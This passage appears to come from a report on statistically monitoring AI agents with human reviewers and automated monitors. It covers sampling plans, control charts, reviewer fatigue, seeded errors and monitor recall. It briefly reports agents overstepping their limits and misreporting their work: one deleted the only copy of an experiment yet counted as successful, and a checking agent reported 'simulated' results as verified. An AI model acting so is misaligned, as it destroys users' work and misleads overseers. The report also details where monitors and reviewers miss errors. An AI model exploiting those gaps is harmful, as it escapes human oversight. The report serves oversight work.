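If a reviewer needs five minutes to understand the task and one minute to check each action, and r is 0.3, the optimal m is 3.4. Checking three actions per trajectory gives about 40% more information per hour than checking one, while checking ten gives 8% more than checking one. Checking several actions per trajectory also lets the company estimate its own r, although at a 1% error rate it would take about a month to collect a few dozen pairs of errors.

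Spreading reviews across trajectories doesn't remove the correlation caused by faults that all the agents share on a given day. Suppose any two actions on the same day have a correlation of only 0.01. The day's 500 reviews still measure that day's error rate properly, but they estimate the long-run rate only as precisely as 83 independent reviews would, and extra reviews that day could never raise that equivalent number above 100. A control chart's baseline should therefore come from many days, even if the company reviews fewer actions on each.

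### Action or trajectory?

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer records, reads some emails, saves the relevant data to a working file and sends the summary through an external email service. Each step looks acceptable on its own, but the email includes raw customer data. A reviewer who sampled only the search or the saved file would pass it, and even the email might look harmless to someone who didn't know where its contents came from.

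In tests, an AI model that judged one step at a time caught 53% of the trajectories with violations and wrongly flagged 38% of the safe ones. A monitor that tracked the most sensitive data and most powerful tools used so far caught 95% and wrongly flagged 12%. The comparison favours the monitor, because the monitor classified actions by much the same rules that defined a violation. But anyone who sees only one of the early steps can't detect the leak.

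Other failures contain no wrong action for reviewers to sample. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and found that only 66 contained a step that put the goal out of reach. In most of the rest, the agent stopped before finishing the task.

Reading only the end of a trajectory is an unreliable way to find failures. Rahman and colleagues found that the last step looked correct in 84% of failed runs. One agent that ran out of disk space deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a weeks-long experiment, and its run still counted as a success.

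*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) gives the strongest evidence for reading the whole record. It examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The original fault typically occurred 18% of the way through a run, long before the failure became visible. In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one run, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the result as verified.

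An AI model annotated the runs, and the study doesn't report checking the full set of labels against human annotations. In runs where humans had labeled the decisive step, the model's choice of origin was within one step of theirs 59% of the time. Every run in the sample had failed, so the study can't show how often reviewers would find similar warning signs in runs that succeeded.

On balance, the trajectory should be the default unit of review, even though it gives somewhat less statistical power for the same reviewing time. Suppose reading a whole trajectory of 25 actions takes as long as ten separate action reviews, so the team can read 50 trajectories a day instead of 500 single actions. With a 1% error rate per action and r at 0.3, about 6% of trajectories contain an error, and if the rate per action doubles, about 12% do. Reading 50 trajectories supplies about two-thirds as much evidence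 of the doubling as reviewing 500 single actions from separate trajectories, and it can also reveal leaks and abandoned tasks. Single-action review still makes sense for errors that are obvious on sight, such as a payment to the wrong account, and for risky actions that need approval before they run.

The company has to set a separate AQL for trajectories, since 1% of actions and 1% of trajectories are very different standards. It also has to count errors and reviews in the same unit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so the figures give a rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is what users experience.

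### Forming batches

Quality engineers divide work into rational subgroups, in which conditions are alike within each group and changes show up as differences between groups. The Department of Defense similarly asks for batches of a single type, made under essentially the same conditions and at essentially the same time. For agents, the natural dividing lines are:

- Model version, because a new version can change the error rate of every task at once.
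- Task type, because some work is much more error-prone.
- Permissions, because an agent that can send money can make errors that a read-only agent can't.

Violation rates can vary greatly by task type. Dhodapkar and Pishori recorded violations in 3% of code-debugging trajectories, 4% in system administration, 80% in data handling and 100% in research and communication. They designed the scenarios to contain opportunities for violations, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary work, but the pooled rate of 52% is not close to the rate for any of the four groups. Warning signs can also differ by task type. In Naagarajan and Streif's data, failed runs tended to be longer than successful ones in airline tasks and slightly shorter in retail tasks.

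Dividing the work too finely leaves too few reviews in each batch. Three model versions, ten task types and three levels of permission make 90 combinations, so each gets five or six of the 500 daily reviews. The CUSUM that needs about 1,200 reviews to detect a doubling from 1% to 2% would take seven months to do so in one combination. By then, the company may well have replaced the model.

A company with few reviewers should judge groups separately only if their error rates or the consequences of their errors clearly differ. It can combine the rest into one batch and sample each group in proportion to its size, as the military standard allows. If reviewers record the version, task type and permissions with each verdict, engineers can still break down the results by group after a signal. A small group with dangerous permissions needs more than its proportional share of reviews, and the company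 must then weight the results when it calculates an overall error rate.

### What should reset the record

A model update calls for new batches as well as a new baseline, and for a return to normal inspection if the old version had qualified for a reduced sample. The same applies to a new tool, wider permissions or a substantial rewrite of the prompt. For a minor wording change, a dated log entry is probably enough.

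The switching rules depend on results from earlier batches, so they offer little protection for the first batch from a new version. For isolated batches, the Department of Defense advises choosing a plan by its limiting quality. Keeping the 500 reviews but lowering the acceptance number from 10 to 5 cuts the chance of accepting a day with 2% errors from 58% to 7%. The stricter plan also rejects 38% of days with exactly 1% errors, but only 4% of days with 0.5%. That seems reasonable for a few days after an update, when the company can still go back to the old version.

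Running the two versions side by side is better still, because both then get the same mix of tasks. The company needs about 1,800 independent reviews of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the error rate from 1% to 2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At 250 reviews a day per version, this takes about a week.

Frequent resets can hide a problem. A CUSUM takes 7.5 days on average to detect a rise from 1% to 1.5%, so a team that edits its prompt every week and resets the score to zero each time would often erase the evidence just before a signal. A change to the agent should cancel the benefits of a good record but preserve evidence of trouble. With a CUSUM, the company can raise the score to half the threshold if it is below that, leave it unchanged otherwise, and clear it only after someone has found and corrected the cause.

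### When the baseline moves on its own

Some agents change without any update, because they store what they learn from their work and from one another. Helm and colleagues simulated five agents that asked one another 50 questions, ten of which had answers that changed over time. Fixed limits kept raising alarms as the agents learned. Agents that kept their first answers fell to about 20% accuracy on those ten questions, while agents that replaced old answers did much better, so the alarms came from changes the agents needed to make.

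Limits recalculated from a moving window avoid those alarms, but they leave the chart limited time to detect a lasting shift. Helm and colleagues prove that such a shift raises the alarm rate only until all the data in the window comes from after the shift. The new behaviour is then the baseline. Suppose a company uses a 30-day window and its error rate rises from 1% to 1.2%. A well-tuned chart with a fixed baseline takes 22 days to detect this, and by then nearly three-quarters of the moving window reflects the higher rate. A CUSUM also has limited time to detect the shift if its reference comes from the window.

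In the simulation, one agent began replacing its answers with a useless stock phrase, eventually 75% of the time. When the change took 10 rounds, the chart signalled clearly. When it took 800 rounds, with a window of 200, the chart stayed mostly within its limits while the other agents' accuracy fell and settled at a lower level. These were simple question-answering agents, so the speeds don't carry over to a real company, but the proof about the window doesn't depend on those speeds.

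A company whose agents learn can use a moving baseline to catch sudden changes and a fixed one to measure how much the agents have changed in total. Tasks whose correct answers never change help to show whether the total change is an improvement. In the simulation, healthy agents stayed almost perfect on these tasks even as their other answers changed, so a drop in accuracy on them would be hard to explain as learning.

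## When reviewers miss errors

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer who looks at an error recognises it. In practice, reviewers miss some errors and also mark some correct actions as errors. Reviewer sensitivity, s, is the probability that a reviewer shown an error recognises it. The false alarm rate, a, is the probability that a reviewer marks a correct action as an error. If p is the true error rate, reviewers on average report

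apparent error rate = ps + (1 − p)a.

If 1% of actions are wrong (p), and reviewers catch 70% of those errors (s) but also flag 1% of correct actions (a), the apparent error rate is 0.7% + 0.99%, or about 1.7%. More than half of the reported errors are false alarms, and reviewers miss 30% of the real errors in the sample.

### How both mistakes bend the curve

The table shows the probability that the plan (500, 10) accepts a day's batch.

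| True error rate | Perfect reviewers | s = 70%, no false alarms | s = 70%, a = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 92% |
| 1% | 99% | 99.9% | 77% |
| 2% | 58% | 90% | 36% |
| 3% | 12% | 52% | 10% |
| 4% | 1% | 18% | 2% |

Misses stretch the operating characteristic curve to the right by a factor of 1/s. The error rate that the plan accepts only 10% of the time rises from 3.1% to 4.4%. False alarms push the curve back to the left, and at a 3% error rate the two effects roughly cancel. But the plan then rejects almost a quarter of days with a 1% error rate, so it is worse at telling good days from bad ones.

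False alarms are easy to remove, because a colleague can recheck the ten or so actions that reviewers mark as errors each day. Missed errors are among the other 490, so finding them means repeating nearly all the reviews. The rest of this section therefore assumes there are no false alarms and sets a to zero.

A control chart can still detect a rise in the error rate when reviewers' sensitivity s is low, as long as s stays constant, because the apparent rate doubles when the true rate does. But if the true rate doubles from 1% to 2% while fatigue halves s from 70% to 35%, the apparent rate stays at 0.7% and the chart gives no signal.

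Review catches a catastrophic error only if the error is sampled (probability f) and the reviewer recognises it (probability s), so the effective sampling fraction is fs. The average number of occurrences up to and including the first one noticed rises from 1/f with perfect reviewers to 1/(fs). The upper bound on the error rate after n clean reviews rises from 3/n to 3/(ns).

### Approval out of habit

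A recent experiment found a sensitivity far below 70%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users for permission before running commands. Its "auto mode" replaces those prompts with an automated check that blocks commands it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares the two.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

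Testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The check blocked 800 that testers approved and allowed only 6 that testers caught. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People who approved without reading may also have got through more prompts, which would explain part of that drop.

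Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users overall approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many click through by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they read some dialogues more carefully than others.

Anthropic sells this product and was justifying a new default. Its post gives no false alarm rate for the check in this experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports tests in which the check blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real dangerous ones. In that post, Anthropic advises against using the check in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

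The human figure is probably also too low for a dedicated review team, because the prompts interrupted coding work the testers had to finish, and none of their own projects were at risk. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 34 people each saw seven prompts where an agent was overstepping its task. They approved 40% of these, so their sensitivity was about 60%.

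Sensitivity also depends on what the reviewer can see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

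Suppose the company's reviewers were no better than Anthropic's testers. With f at 0.5% and s at 13.6%, a catastrophic error would occur about 1,470 times, on average, before reviewers noticed it, instead of 200. If a year of sampling found no catastrophic errors, about 4,400 could still have occurred, instead of 600. Approving all 100 risky actions in advance would stop about 12% of catastrophic errors instead of 90%. If one action in ten were an error on a given day, the plan (500, 10) would accept that day 92% of the time.

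A long run of approvals is therefore poor evidence that an agent deserves more freedom. If reviewers catch 5% of errors, 1,000 approvals provide about as much evidence as 50 perfect reviews. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

### Why better agents make worse reviewers

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early laboratory study in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

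Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this happens to experts at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases in one session, knowing it was a study. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% in the clinic. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those cancers were visible to someone expecting them. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, but the radiologists did worse in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

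Detection also depends on how rare each kind of target is. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches from a smartphone game in which players screened airport baggage for 78 kinds of illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers who often see minor errors could therefore still miss a kind of catastrophic error they have never seen.

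*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had no significant effect on people's ability to tell a target from its surroundings, but it made them much more inclined to answer that nothing was there. Professionals were not significantly less affected than novices. The average effect may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Few of the studies tested target rates below 1%, the range in which a company would hope its agents' error rate falls.

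This suggests that a company can lose part of the benefit of a better agent. Suppose people review every action, and their sensitivity matches the two figures from the game. With a 1.2% error rate, they miss 8% of the 1,200 errors in 100,000 actions, so 96 get through. If the agents improve tenfold, to 0.12%, reviewers miss 73% of the 120 errors, so 88 get through. The errors that reviewers report fall from about 1,100 to 32, which makes the improvement look bigger than it is.

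These figures come from people searching images, which is a different task from reading a command or a log. The two approval experiments fit the pattern, since people who saw seven bad prompts caught a larger share of them than people who saw one, but the experiments also differed in many other ways. It would be prudent to expect some effect and measure its size.

### Seeded errors

The direct way to measure s is to plant known errors among the real actions and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and, as soon as a screener catches one, tells them that the weapon was not real. For agents, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes planting wrong but harmless proposals that the system blocks before they take effect. It argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous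 in practice than company policy states.

Measuring s, the share of errors that reviewers catch, takes little extra work. If the company plants five errors a day among its 500 daily reviews, it will have planted 100 after 20 days. If reviewers catch 70 of them, s is probably between 61% and 79%. The company has to leave the planted errors out of the count when it judges the batch.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to how many errors they catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents on several tasks. Their confidence was about the same on every task, but the share of defects they found varied widely.

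Planting errors can also improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search displays for letters, and added planted targets with feedback after each. In one experiment, where a quarter of the displays were planted, detection of the ordinary targets rose from 68% to 76%, with no significant rise in false alarms. If the company used a quarter of its 500 reviews for planted errors and got the same gain, reviewers would find fewer real errors, because they would catch 76% of those in 375 reviews instead of 68% of those in 500. Planting a few errors to measure sensitivity is still well worthwhile, but planting many helps overall only if sensitivity starts very low.

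Briefly showing reviewers many errors may be a more efficient way to change what they expect. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, describes a test where airport screeners detected threats better when threats were common, and the improvement lasted when threats became rare again. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier set of experiments tried seven remedies, and only such bursts, combined with feedback, raised detection. They also raised false alarms, but a second look can remove those.

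Feedback on every verdict can make reviewers miss more errors. Caruso and colleagues found a larger low-prevalence effect in studies that gave such feedback, probably because most of it confirms that nothing was there. So it seems better to tell reviewers which planted errors they caught or missed than to confirm every clean verdict.

Like the planted defects in the ammunition specification, seeding measures only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Becker and colleagues also had students look for two different letters at once. Planting only one of the letters improved detection of that letter but not of the other. A company that keeps planting wrong payments may therefore see its measured s rise while its reviewers remain just as likely to miss leaked data. Planted errors may also be more obvious than real ones, especially if an agent disguises its errors on purpose.

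Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, suggest also using cases from the company's own history. Experts judge these cases with plenty of time, and the company then compares their verdicts with what reviewers catch under a normal workload.

Another check uses the errors that agents are making now. Two reviewers read the same actions without seeing each other's verdicts. If the second finds 40 errors and the first found 28 of those, the first reviewer's sensitivity is about 28/40, or 70%. At a 1% error rate, both reviewers must read about 5,700 actions to collect those 40 errors. The estimate is too high if some errors are hard for everyone, and it leaves out any errors that both reviewers always miss.

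### Workload limits

Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. If the load exceeds the limit, the company slows or pauses its agents, or adds reviewers. Reid and colleagues don't say what the limits should be, but a company can find its own by planting errors at different points in a shift and seeing when detection starts to fall.

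The best daily limit on reviews can be lower than the number people can complete. If a team does n reviews a day, the number of errors it finds is proportional to n · s, where s is its average sensitivity. Suppose s is 80% minus 0.1 percentage points for every review done that day. At 500 reviews, s is 30% and n · s is 150. At 400 reviews, s is 40% and n · s is 160, so the team finds 7% more errors with a fifth fewer reviews. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and similarly finds that the agent was safest when it escalated fewer than all of its actions. Neither calculation shows how quickly real reviewers tire.

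### Longer reviews and second readers

Suppose a one-minute review catches 40% of errors and a three-minute review catches 90%. In 500 minutes, reviewers can do 500 short reviews, which on average catch as many errors as 200 perfect reviews, or 167 long ones, which catch as many as 150. Short reviews are therefore better for estimating a common error rate, as long as the catch rate s is known and stable. Long reviews are better for risky actions that need approval, because the company has to check every action and any error it misses takes effect.

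Giving reviewers more time doesn't guarantee a higher s. Becker and colleagues list forced delays among the remedies that failed to eliminate the low-prevalence effect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Review time is probably better spent on a specific check, such as comparing a payment with its invoice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an experiment with 199 participants in which interfaces that made people think for themselves before accepting an AI's answer reduced overreliance, but explanations of the answer did not. The most effective designs were the least popular, so a company that chooses its review screen by user satisfaction may reject the most effective ones.

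A second reader raises sensitivity from s to 1 − (1 − s)² if the two readers' misses are independent. A sensitivity of 70% would rise to 91%, but one of 13.6% would rise to only 25%. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which using two readers reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it didn't. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting test cases did no better than double reading.

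How much a second review helps depends on whether the two reviewers' errors are independent. The cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic but all found later look like lapses, which a second reader would often catch. But Anthropic's figures suggest that its testers and its automated check tended to miss the same commands. The testers caught only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the automated check allowed, compared with about 16 expected if their errors were independent. Adding the testers' review to the automated check would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

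If each reader catches 70% of errors (s = 70%) and readers miss errors independently, two readers together catch 91%. For random sampling, a second reader is still usually a poor use of time, because reading 250 actions twice finds fewer errors than reading 500 once. For the 100 risky actions a day that need approval, a second reader adds 100 reviews a day but raises the share of all catastrophic errors that the company stops from 63% to 82%.

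## Using automated scores to choose what people review

An automated monitor can score all 100,000 actions the company's agents take each day, but human reviewers can check only 500. Reviewers miss errors too, but their verdicts are usually more trustworthy than a score, so it makes sense to use the scores to choose which actions people review.

Suppose agents take 100,000 actions a day and 1% of them, or 1,000, are errors. The monitor flags 2,000 actions, and 700 of them are errors. The other 300 errors are among the 98,000 actions it doesn't flag, so the error rate is 35% in the flagged group and 0.3% in the rest.

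### Giving actions unequal chances of review

In a random sample of 500 actions, reviewers would find about five errors. If they instead draw 300 from the flagged group and 200 from the rest, they would find about 106. But the error rate in that sample is 21%, far above the true rate of about 1%.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this. If an action had probability πᵢ of being reviewed, an error found there counts as 1/πᵢ errors:

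estimated errors = Σ 1/πᵢ, summed over the errors that reviewers found.

Each error has probability πᵢ of adding 1/πᵢ to the total, so it adds one on average. A flagged action has a 15% chance of review, so each error found among flagged actions counts as 6.7. An unflagged action has about a 0.2% chance, so each error found there counts as 490. If reviewers find 105 flagged errors and one unflagged error, the estimate is 700 + 490 = 1,190. On about 54% of days they find no unflagged errors, and the estimate is around 700. Over many days the estimates average 1,000.

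Every action needs some chance of review, because weighting can't correct for actions that are never reviewed. If reviewers checked only flagged actions, the estimate would stay near 700 however many errors the monitor missed. Very small chances are also a problem, because an error found in an action with a one in 100,000 chance of review would count as 100,000 errors. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a minimum chance of review for every item.

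The best division of reviews depends on their purpose:

| Reviews a day | Errors found | Standard error of the estimated 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 5 | 445 |
| 500 flagged | 175 | no valid estimate |
| 300 flagged, 200 unflagged | 106 | 387 |
| 75 flagged, 425 unflagged | 28 | 285 |

Reviewers should check only flagged actions if the goal is to find and fix as many errors as possible, but they should spend most of their time on the much larger unflagged group if the goal is to estimate the error rate. Gao and colleagues prove that an item's chance of review, within set minimum and maximum values, should be proportional to the standard deviation of the human verdict given what is known before review. For a yes-or-no verdict this is √(p(1 − p)), or 0.48 for a flagged action and 0.055 for an unflagged one. Flagged actions should therefore have about nine times the chance of review,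 which gives the last row of the table. The 500 reviews in that row estimate the error rate as precisely as about 1,220 random ones.

The estimate stays unbiased even if the monitor is inaccurate. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) makes this point about using a classifier to choose which online comments people check. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it, because people give the final verdicts. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) likewise finds that the sampling strategy affects the efficiency of its label audits but not their validity.

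### Auditing what the monitor did not flag

Checking only flagged actions measures the monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, but not its recall, the share of all errors that it flags. Every error reviewers find this way is one the monitor caught, so its recall seems to be 100%. Statisticians call this verification bias. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the need to correct for it to a 1983 paper.

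*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives the example of a language model that labelled job postings as remote or not. Judged against the text of the postings, about 95% of its "remote" labels were right. The labels would have passed a precision check, but the harm to later analysis came from the remote jobs that the model missed, and it depended on which jobs those were. Monitors of agents have the same problem, because missing a random 30% of errors is very different from missing every leak of customer data.

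Measuring recall on real errors requires reviewing some unflagged actions. If reviewers check 200 of these a day, they find about 18 missed errors in a month. The 95% interval for the number missed each day runs from about 170 to 460, which puts recall between 60% and 80%.

The same audit provides almost no information about how many rare errors the monitor misses. Suppose the monitor correctly flagged 20 data leaks during the month, and reviewers found none in 6,000 unflagged actions. By the rule of three, the monitor could have missed as many as 1,470 leaks, so its recall could be as low as 1.3%.

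To be 95% confident that fewer than 20 errors went unflagged, reviewers would have to check about 409,000 of the month's 2.94 million unflagged actions, which would take more than two years. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves that any audit that is valid regardless of where the missed items are must check essentially as many. The company can check fewer actions by concentrating on those that scored just below the threshold, but only if it assumes that the missed errors are likely to be there.

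The low-prevalence effect is also likely to be strongest in this part of the audit, where only 0.3% of actions are errors. If reviewers miss many of these errors, the audit will overstate the monitor's recall. The company can mix flagged and unflagged actions in one queue and hide the monitor's verdict. In a queue of 300 flagged and 200 unflagged actions, 21% are errors, so reviewers have more reason to stay alert.

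A shortage of known errors also limits what a company can guarantee about the monitor's threshold. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) turns a monitor's successive scores for a run into a rule for stopping the agent. It uses labelled runs to set a threshold so that, with high confidence, the rule wrongly stops no more than a chosen share of successful runs. On one dataset, ending failing runs early let the agent keep up to 90% of its accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

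The rule limits false alarms but not misses. Sadhuka and colleagues note that the same method can limit misses instead if it has labelled examples of bad trajectories. To guarantee with 95% confidence that it misses at most 10% of bad trajectories, it needs at least 29 of these examples. A 1% limit requires at least 299. If 6% of trajectories contain an error, the company has to read about 480 trajectories to find 29 bad ones and about 5,000 to find 299. At 50 a day, that takes about 10 days for the 10% limit and 100 days for the 1% limit.

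### Prediction-powered estimation

Reviewers can also sample actions at random, with the monitor's scores used afterwards to sharpen the estimate. This is called prediction-powered inference:

estimate = monitor's average over all actions + average of (human verdict − monitor verdict) over the reviewed actions.

The second term corrects the monitor's bias. Suppose the monitor flags 2% of all actions. In a random sample of 500 actions, it flags 10 and reviewers find 5 errors. The estimate is 2% + (5 − 10)/500 = 1%.

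This estimate is more precise when the difference between the two verdicts varies less. The monitor in this example gives so many false flags that the difference has a variance of 0.0159, compared with 0.0099 for the human verdict alone, so the company would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the monitor.

A refinement called PPI++ fixes this by multiplying the monitor's verdict by a weight λ in both terms. The best weight is the covariance of the human and monitor verdicts divided by the variance of the monitor's verdict. Here λ is about 0.35, and the variance falls to 0.0075, so 500 reviews provide as much information as about 660 without the monitor. The company gains more by using the scores to choose what to review.

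*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tested a similar correction with an AI model that labelled test sessions as successes or failures and was right 82% of the time. The method saved about 70% of the true labels, but it needed 8,943 sessions to reach the target, compared with 3,045 if every label had been correct. This suits a company whose agents produce far more actions than people can review, but it is less suitable if each test session is expensive.

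### Monitoring an error rate with few labels

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, February 2026) applied the correction to a stream of results. The method tracks a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began, and raises an alarm when that bound exceeds an upper bound on the normal rate plus a tolerance. The bounds are anytime-valid, and the limit on false alarms holds no matter how inaccurate the monitor is.

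In one experiment, a small language model answered questions from several standard tests, and a second model supplied the automated labels. Each time step had one item with a true label and 15 without. The questions became harder from step 200, and the true average error rate exceeded the allowed level at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 when it used true labels alone. In an image task, the alarm came at about step 760 instead of 800. A method that used no true labels raised no alarm during that test.

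Better monitors led to faster alarms. With an adaptive weight, an alarm took an average of 509 steps with the weakest labelling model and 450 with the strongest. The gains are modest, and they come from tasks where errors are much more common than 1%.

Averaging from the start is a bigger drawback for long-running agents. Suppose the error rate is 1% for 30 days and then doubles to 2%, and the company tolerates an average of 1.5%. The average doesn't reach that level for another 30 days, so even a perfect monitor of that average would be late. A CUSUM avoids this by resetting, so credit from the good days doesn't build up.

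*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) offers a way around this by showing that monitor predictions can be added to any procedure built from e-values, including detectors of recent change. The method requires the chance of review to be at least 1 − a/b, where a and b are the smallest and largest factors by which one verdict can multiply the evidence. At a review rate of 0.5%, b can be only about 0.5% larger than a, so the bets have to be small.

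### Where the next human label is worth most

A company with several kinds of work also has to decide which of them needs more labels. In April 2026, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, studied this problem for a fixed labelling budget. If A is the variance that remains in a task after the best use of the AI's predictions, w is the importance of the task and c is the cost of a label, then the ideal number of labels is proportional to

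√(wA/c).

In the earlier example of ten processes, nine have an error rate of 0.5% and one has a rate of 10%. With equal weights and costs, the bad process would get about 160 of the 500 reviews instead of 50. This calculation excludes any help from a monitor. The weights can also account for the consequences of an error.

The company doesn't know A in advance, so Ye and colleagues' policy estimates it while using the budget. The policy starts with three labels per task, then gives each new label to the task where it might reduce the total error most, based on an optimistic estimate of A. The optimistic estimate matters when errors are rare, because a task would otherwise seem to need no more checking after three reviews found no errors.

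In 500 simulations of 100 survey questions, the quality of the AI predictions varied. The allocation policy matched the accuracy of uniform allocation with 17.9% to 22.7% fewer labels, for uniform budgets between 1,000 and 2,000 labels. Both methods used the same AI-corrected estimates, so the saving came only from how they allocated labels.

On a real survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, the saving was at most 4.5%. The gain depends on how much the tasks differ. In the simulations, the policy reduced error by only 2.7% when the questions were similar and by 24.3% when they varied most. A company whose processes have similar error rates could reasonably divide its reviews equally instead of using the policy.

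Ham and colleagues (September 2026) count the cost of the AI monitor itself. Their policy, SCALE, extends Wald's sequential test. It sends each item to the AI, directly to a person, or to the AI first and then possibly a person, and stops when the evidence is strong enough. In their benchmark example, SCALE cost up to 39% less than using only people or only AI, whichever was cheaper. It relied almost entirely on people when human review was cheap and almost entirely on the AI when human review was very expensive.

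Unlike prediction-powered estimation, SCALE treats the AI monitor's verdicts as evidence in their own right, so it requires knowing how often they are wrong. With that knowledge, detection can be very fast. If the company's true error rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the share of actions flagged would rise from 2% to about 2.7%. Each monitor verdict provides only 0.0011 nats of evidence of the doubling, compared with 0.0039 for a human review. But the monitor gives 100,000 verdicts a day, so it could reach the cautious threshold of 11.5 nats in about two and a half hours instead of six days.

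Flags would rise by the same amount if the agents were no worse but the monitor's false alarm rate went from 1.3% to 2%. Reviewers can tell which happened by checking 100 flagged actions. They would find about 52 errors if the agents had got worse, and about 26 if the false alarm rate had risen. SCALE can estimate the monitor's error rates from a pilot sample that people also label, but an update to the agent or the monitor could make that pilot out of date.

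### Cao's bound on detection delay

How quickly can any method detect a change when labels are scarce? Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, gives a lower bound, published in November. Suppose a monitoring rule requests labels for a share b of actions while the process is safe, and decides when to request them using only its own past labels. Its worst-case delay is then at least about

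ln A / h + 1/b,

measured in actions. A sets the strictness on false alarms: the chance of one within the first m actions can be at most m/A. The evidence per label, h, comes from the same formula as for the CUSUM, with the highest error rate that counts as safe as p₀ and the rate after the change as p₁. "Worst-case" means the least favourable moment for the change and the least favourable history before it. The bound holds to leading order, when b is small and A is large.

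The two terms add because they describe successive delays. If the company labels one action in 200 and the error rate rises just after a label, the labels can't reveal the change until the next one, 200 actions later, when evidence can start to accumulate. Cao also shows that the limit on early false alarms is essential, because a rule that only has to meet a target average run length can beat the bound.

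For a rise from 1% to 2%, with A at 20 million actions (200 days), the bound is about 4,300 + 200 = 4,500 actions, or just over an hour. But getting close to that bound would require people to label almost all of those 4,300 actions as they happen. Cao's budget applies only to safe data, so it allows labelling to surge after a change.

A fixed staff can't do that. At 500 reviews a day, collecting 4,300 labels takes nearly nine days, during which the agents take about 860,000 actions. The delay is then roughly ln A/(bh), and the wait of 200 actions for the first label adds little to it. That wait matters more when a change is drastic. If half of all actions suddenly became errors, about ten labels would be enough evidence, and a small team could review ten actions immediately if it were alerted.

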